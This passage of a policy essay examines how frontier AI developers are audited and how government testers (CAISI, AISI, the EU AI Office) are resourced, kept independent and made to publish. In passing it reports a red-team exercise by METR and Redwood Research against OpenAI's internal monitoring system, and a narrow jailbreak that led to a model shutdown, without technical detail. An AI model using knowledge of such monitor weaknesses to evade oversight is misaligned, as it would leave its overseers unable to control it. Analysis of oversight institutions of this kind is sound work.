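The researchers chose about half of the factories at random, randomly assigned auditors to them, and paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers later repeated a sample of the readings, and in the second year the auditors earned more for accuracy. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. Their factories also cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts among the worst polluters. Very few studies of auditing show a reduction in harm.

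Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Frontier developers could pay a levy into a fund that pays the auditors. This would matter more here than in most industries because auditors would have so few clients. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors elsewhere often consider their independence threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of their annual fees. A firm whose only clients were six frontier developers paying equal fees would get about 17% from each.

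Random assignment is harder with so few qualified auditors, but a fund could still pick one of three suitable firms at random for each developer. It could keep that firm on for two years to give it time to learn how the developer works.

Repeat checks should work better for AI than for smoke, because a developer can store the exact model and the logs. Suppose an auditor falsifies five results and a second team repeats a random 20% of them. The chance of catching at least one is about 67%:

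1 − 0.8^5 = 0.67

Other parts of the Gujarat result may not transfer to AI. Everyone there agreed on how to measure particulates and where the limit was, so a dishonest reading was easy to identify. Two honest AI auditors could disagree about whether Halyard's help to a novice was "meaningful". The factories also had a regulator that could punish them, which may be why they responded to honest audits by polluting less. And since the researchers introduced the reforms together, they can't show which one mattered most. A government that copied only the central fund might see a much smaller improvement.

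METR avoids client fees differently, by relying on donations. Its *Updates* page reports about $71 million in new commitments over the six months to August 2026. METR does not accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but companies do give it free computing credits and access, which it uses in its research. An evaluator funded this way can still worry that a company will withdraw access.

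### METR inside Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic shows how the terms of access have changed in a year. In its first review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) found that the redactions were justified on balance. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a lighter review published on 20 October 2026, was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions.

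By then, Anthropic had promised much deeper access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and desks.

METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was the first big result. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people just over 11 weeks, and that METR interviewed about 15 members of staff. Anthropic did not pay METR. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR had unusually deep access to the company's records and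 researchers, but it tested models less than an ordinary red team would.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. On Anthropic's combined benchmark score, the estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

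METR also compared what Anthropic had told the public in August with what it had written privately. Brinsa reports that the public version described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that the overall acceleration might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

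Anthropic's wording was defensible, since it believed the true figure was probably lower. It was also misleading, because the company's own safety policy treats a doubling as a threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not work on the assessment, explains that to meet this threshold, progress must be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's report, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. It had already warned that it might do so imminently, so METR's work may have made little difference to the timing.

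The redactions prevent outsiders from checking most of this. Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, particularly in a report about how fast AI is accelerating. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and where the redactions mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. But METR admitted, in a passage quoted by Brinsa, that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

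The critics who spoke to Krywko had expected this problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised in September that the company would not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, replied that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". A second auditor who could read the unredacted version would help a lot. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, having the auditor confirm that the public summary is fair, and sending disputes about redactions to arbitration. In METR's case, Anthropic made the final decision about redacting its own secrets.

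Edwards also called embedding auditors among a company's staff "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", and Chiodo worried that auditors would make friends with the staff at Friday drinks and then find it hard to criticise them. METR's public criticism of the August report is some evidence against this, but its staff had been embedded for less than three months. Rotating auditors every year or so would reduce the risk, but some knowledge would be lost each time.

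### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors who rely on interviews need the people they interview to feel safe talking. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

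The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can be authorised to talk to an evaluator and still share something he shouldn't, and a company can enforce a real confidentiality rule more harshly against its critics. OpenAI and METR did not publicly end their cooperation. On 22 October, METR's *Updates* announced the results of a three-week exercise in which one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities.

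Whoever is right, other employees have probably become more careful about what they tell an evaluator. A company could reduce the damage by writing down in advance which topics staff may discuss with auditors, and promising not to punish anyone for answering honestly within those limits. Auditors should also be able to interview people without a manager in the room. Otherwise an engineer who knows about the missing Halyard session has to guess whether she will be fired for mentioning it.

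### The White House accord and its December deadline

In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that included independent audits, so they will soon have to find auditors. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

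The accord had no dates until early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has now agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. It lists xAI's owner, SpaceX, as the signatory. By the same date, each company must form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

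The companies choose and hire their auditors, and presumably pay them. Gujarat's factories had the same arrangement when 59% of them exceeded the pollution limit and auditors reported only 7%. AI companies may be more honest, and their auditors may care more about their own reputations, but the accord relies on nothing stronger to keep the audits accurate.

None of the dated commitments specifies what an auditor must see or publish, and Stan notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the deadline for hiring an external auditor by signing a contract on December 31, either with a firm that will spend three weeks reading its policies or with one that will have a year of access to its models, logs and staff.

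The contracts will therefore matter more than the deadline. If companies published the terms, outsiders could see the level of assurance, the fee, the limits on access and who settles disputes about redactions. The White House could ask for this without a new law. The FRONTIER Act would go further by having the government license the auditing firms, but Congress hasn't passed it.

Anthropic may need to do little more, since it already works with METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Brundage and colleagues would also keep auditing strictly separate from consulting, which could be awkward for any large firm that advises clients on using AI.

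### Cost, secrecy and too few auditors

Money is the weakest objection to auditing frontier developers, since a $1 million audit would add 0.5% to the cost of developing a $200 million model. Staff time and delay are more serious problems, and they would burden a developer with a small budget much more than Google. Auditors could charge smaller developers less and use a central fund to cover the difference, or give them the shorter kind of audit.

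A better objection is that audits put companies' secrets at risk. Every auditor who knows a company's secrets is another target for thieves, and one who works for several companies could accidentally pass information between them. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March, and that in May attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive in either case. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, and staff discuss the most sensitive models only by code name. Less material has to leave a company when auditors work on its premises and computers, as METR's team does at Anthropic.

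The shortage of auditors is real but may be smaller than it sounds. METR's November assessment took about 28 person-weeks. If six developers each needed ten studies of that size every year, the work would take 1,680 person-weeks, or about 37 people working 45 weeks a year. Dozens of suitable people surely exist, but many of them work for the companies or own shares in them. Chiodo also told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team.

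Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics and letting specialists work under a lead auditor. They would bar only the lead from holding shares in the company, as long as everyone else discloses theirs. They also want limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, because a small firm might otherwise avoid the riskiest developers for fear of being sued. None of this can happen by 31 December, so some of the first audits under the accord will probably be shallow.

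A shallow audit could be worse than none if people trust it too much. The public often thinks a financial audit guarantees there is no fraud, but auditors promise much less. Enron and Wirecard passed their audits for years before they collapsed. After Enron, the United States created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI that could repeat some audits and ban audit firms that did bad work.

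Clear labelling would help sooner. A hospital that sees "independently audited" on Halyard's website can't tell whether six people examined the logs for eight weeks or one person read the safety policy in an afternoon. The developer should have to state the level of assurance, the version audited and the date next to that label, and remove the label when the version changes.

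## Whether the government's own testers can be trusted and checked

A government test can mislead people just as a shallow audit can. If officials announce that they have tested Halyard, a hospital will probably make three assumptions, any of which could be wrong: that the testers were competent, that nobody softened the result, and that a bad result would have had consequences.

A testing body needs capacity, meaning the money, people and computers to test properly. It needs enough independence to report bad news without losing its access or having its staff lose their jobs. It also needs openness, so that outsiders can spot its mistakes, and influence, so that someone with power acts on its findings. The table gives a rough assessment of the three main bodies as of early December 2026.

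| | US centre (CAISSI) | AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Skilled but very small | Good | Too early to judge |
| Independence | Weak, and probably getting weaker | Fair, but it needs developers' consent | Can legally demand access |
| Openness | Poor on American models | Good, though many details stay private | Little to judge yet |
| Influence | Slight in the biggest decision of 2026 | Considerable, without legal powers | Strong powers, hardly used |

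### Money, staff and missing directors

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to an Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counted a $10 million loan spread over two years, which brought CAISI's 2026 figure to about $15 million, and put AISI's at almost six times that. Both accounts imply that AISI gets roughly $80–90 million. AISI also has more than three times as many staff.

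Brundage and colleagues estimated that a moderately thorough audit of one AI company costs at least $1 million. At that price, CAISI's annual allocation would pay for at most ten such audits, with nothing left for testing Chinese models or writing guidance.

The testers' skill is less of a problem. Transformer reported in July that many people considered the centre's technical staff among the best in Washington. They included Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. Some of the staff have since left.

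The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained in a letter to the Commerce Department. The head of NIST, Arvind Raman, became acting director while keeping his other job, and the centre still had no permanent director in November.

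### Who the testers answer to

In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office.

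Critics worry that political staff could alter or bury findings to please the tech industry. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but it would be hard to detect under an informal arrangement, since there may be no record of who asked for a change.

Others argue that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. More prominence is plausible, because the centre was easy to ignore while it answered only to the Commerce Department. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* noted that the president's June order on AI gave it no role. The Commerce Department also isn't ideal for overseeing a safety tester, because its main mission is economic growth. As for money, the centre's allocation was still $10 million in November.

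Testers can work closely with political leaders and still be useful, as in Britain. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. But AISI regularly publishes its results, including an embarrassing account of its own accident in July, so outsiders can check ministers' claims against them. The White House, by contrast, brought its testers closer after restricting what they could publish.

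### What the centre stopped publishing

In June, Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the president's order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. In May, the Commerce Department took down an announcement of new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

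The centre continued to publish some research after the pause began, although the Associated Press later described it as having stopped. NIST lists the centre's assessments of two Chinese models from that period, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, as well as a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI. The centre has also published guidance on handling incidents and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise couldn't.

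None of those assessments covers an American model. The public had seen little of CAISI's work on American models before June either, so the pause may have removed fewer reports than one would guess from the headlines. But a hospital choosing between an American model and a Chinese one can read the US government's criticisms of only the Chinese model.

Even the reports on Chinese models have become narrower. Khanna objected that the latest ones leave out findings on censorship and propaganda, although President Trump's AI Action Plan told the centre to study both and publish what was appropriate.

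### The framework that officials kept private

Officials finished the voluntary review framework under Executive Order 14409 by the August deadline. The order classifies the hacking benchmark and the threshold for a "covered" model, but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that the administration wouldn't necessarily "broadcast" something just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

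The public has had no fuller explanation. The order does not require publication, and the White House did not respond when Semafor asked for its reasons. The framework was still private on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

People who attended White House briefings described parts of the framework to Axios. *Scoop* (Axios, 2026) reported that it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national-security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". The framework requires secure storage and detailed logs of who uses a model during the review. Various officials would conduct the review together, which could leave nobody clearly responsible if they disagreed about Halyard.

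Little of this would help an attacker. Most of it is procedure, and companies need to know the procedure to follow it. Semafor found that companies the White House hadn't briefed might not volunteer their models because they knew too little about the process. Secrecy could therefore reduce coverage, which is a serious problem for a voluntary scheme. Stan (2026) adds in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials briefed the big companies and largely left out open-source developers. Even the companies that were briefed are mostly working from memory, according to a September Axios *Scoop* (2026).

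The secrecy has annoyed people who rarely agree about regulation. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told Fortune (2026) that the secrecy was "baffling". Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the process a "de facto licensing regime". The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complained that outsiders would not know the criteria, which companies were involved or which trusted partners would get early access.

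### The NSA's two jobs

The NSA's director decides which models are covered and also helps the Treasury and CISA develop the benchmark and set the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to giving one official both jobs without a qualified outsider to catch mistakes. The director also controls who sees the assessments.

Suppose the benchmark has 100 tasks, the threshold is 60, and Halyard solves 62. A setup error gave away the answers to four of those 62, so the true score is 58. Halyard's developer learns only that the model is covered and has no way to discover the error.

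A mistake in the other direction would be worse. If the testers used poor tools and Halyard scored 45 when a better team would have got 70, the model would not be reviewed at all. AISI made an error of this kind when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest network, and the public knows because AISI disclosed it.

The arrangement can reasonably be defended on the grounds that few people have both the technical skill and the security clearance, and that splitting the job would take longer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also defines the attacker that a nuclear plant must defeat and then scores the plant's performance. But it reports the number of failures to Congress and the public every year, and it has no mission to attack nuclear plants. The NSA hacks foreign networks, so it might prefer to keep a powerful hacking model, or a flaw that the model has found, within a small group. There is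 no evidence that such a preference has influenced a decision, but under the present rules there probably wouldn't be any even if it had.

### Whether anyone acts on the results

The US government has shown that it can shut a model down within hours. According to five Democrats in the U.S. Senate (2026), the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The department cited a secret security concern, apparently a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Some trusted partners got Mythos 5 back two weeks later, and the department lifted all the restrictions on 30 June.

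CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before the shutdown, but Transformer concludes that the tests had little influence on what followed. The decision came out of a struggle between advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and nobody in the government was legally required to listen to the testers.

This case may show a government overreacting to a test result, whereas people usually worry that it will ignore a dangerous one. A trusted expert involved in the decision might have prevented an 18-day disruption if the jailbreak really was narrow, or could have explained the danger if it was serious. Outsiders can't tell which it was because the government hasn't published the finding. The senators warn that such unpredictable decisions could drive customers to Chinese models.

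AISI has no legal power either, but developers and officials pay attention to it. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is decent evidence that AISI contributes more, although companies choose what to include and may have kept some of CAISI's findings confidential. AISI also works closely with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which can turn test results into advice for thousands of organisations.

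### Washington first, London second

AISI's weak point is its access to models. In late September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. It wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). It also said the models should go to Washington first "because they're American companies", as quoted by Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

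The security reason has some merit. A model that can find flaws in American power grids is dangerous to share, and a few weeks' head start would give defenders time to repair the flaws. But if AISI has to wait, it may not finish its test before the model is released. Suppose American agencies take the full 30 days and AISI needs 21. If AISI goes second, the developer must wait 51 days or release the model before AISI has finished. If both start on the first day, both finish within 30 days.

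On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, leaving developers free to give AISI early access again, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). OpenAI evidently still cooperates, since AISI has tested GPT-6.2 Astra. It is less clear whether Anthropic has resumed giving AISI early access, which it skipped once in September before news of the request broke.

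Even a brief interruption showed that AISI's access depends on the goodwill of both the developers and a foreign government, and more British funding would not change that.

### What can reasonably stay secret

There are good reasons to keep some of this work secret, such as protecting the benchmark and withholding jailbreaks that still work.

The case for publishing results is that other people can use them. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House in June to let CAISI publish where possible. He pointed out that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid insecure models. Published methods also let other researchers find errors and build better tests. Budd considers the NSA's expertise valuable too, and thinks the two agencies should work together.

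The arguments for secrecy and for openness mostly apply to different documents. The benchmark's tasks and any unfixed flaws should stay secret. The rules of the process should be public, including who reviews a model, how long they have and how a developer can challenge the outcome. Results should be partly public. AISI's Zero Energy announcement, for example, warned defenders without giving attackers instructions.

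### Outside assessors and inspectors general

The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These are private or university-run organisations, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, that work mainly for the government. They already have secure buildings, staff with security clearances, and experience with AI and hacking. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Using outside assessors would add time and expense, though less than building a new institution.

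This would deal well with mistakes in the benchmark. It would protect less against government pressure, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors. An assessor that embarrassed the NSA might worry about its next contract. Laboratories funded by the Department of Energy would be a safer choice, and they have the computers for the work. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, which seems hard to object to.

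Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, could check whether the testers' findings reach anyone unaltered, and they can read classified files. They could review CAISI as the Homeland Security inspector general has reviewed cyber-threat sharing, counting how many tests it ran, how many findings changed after the testers submitted them, and how many findings led to a decision.

The inspectors general would need to hire AI specialists to judge the tests themselves. Their jobs are also less secure since President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025. The White House has no inspector general, so if CAISSI's officials moved there, inspectors general might be unable to review some of their work.

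### What Congress could do

So far, members of Congress have mostly sent letters. The five senators asked who evaluates models, whether outside experts can take part and how a company can appeal. They requested an unclassified answer with a classified annex if necessary, which is a sensible format for most of this field. But a letter doesn't require any change, and the senators themselves want a law.

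The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June, would write CAISI's role into law, making it harder for a hostile administration to abolish the centre. It also calls for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. The bill would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, which is still only about a quarter of AISI's. An earlier draft of a broader bill would have authorised $100 million.

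More money and a permanent legal basis wouldn't stop an official from suppressing a result. Congress could address that by requiring the centre to send each assessment to the relevant committees and the White House on the same day, with the sensitive parts classified. If the White House then called Halyard safe when the testers had reported otherwise, at least a few legislators would know.

### Delayed reports and a second country

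A fixed timetable for publication would prevent a temporary pause from becoming permanent. Within a week of finishing a test, the centre could publish the model's name, the threat it tested for and how long it spent testing. It could describe any flaws once the developer had fixed them, or after 90 days, a period security researchers often give software companies. Working attacks could stay secret for good. For unreleased models, the timetable could start on the release date.

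Someone outside the testers' chain of command should approve any longer delay. Otherwise officials could label every awkward finding a security risk. Telling readers where redactions affected the conclusions, as METR did at Anthropic, would also help, because readers could at least see how much is missing.

Parallel testing by two countries would be harder for one government to suppress. CAISI and AISI already have an agreement to share research and testing, and in July they assessed Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. But Kimi K3's weights were about to become public, so neither body depended on an American company for access. For closed models, the two governments would need to agree in writing that both get access on the same day and that neither can ask a developer to deny the other access.

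The teams should also record their findings separately, because a joint report can hide disagreements. And if the American team weren't allowed to publish, the British one still could.

The EU AI Office could be a useful third tester, because companies would still have a legal duty to give it access even if the White House objected. The Office would first need to find people who can run the tests.
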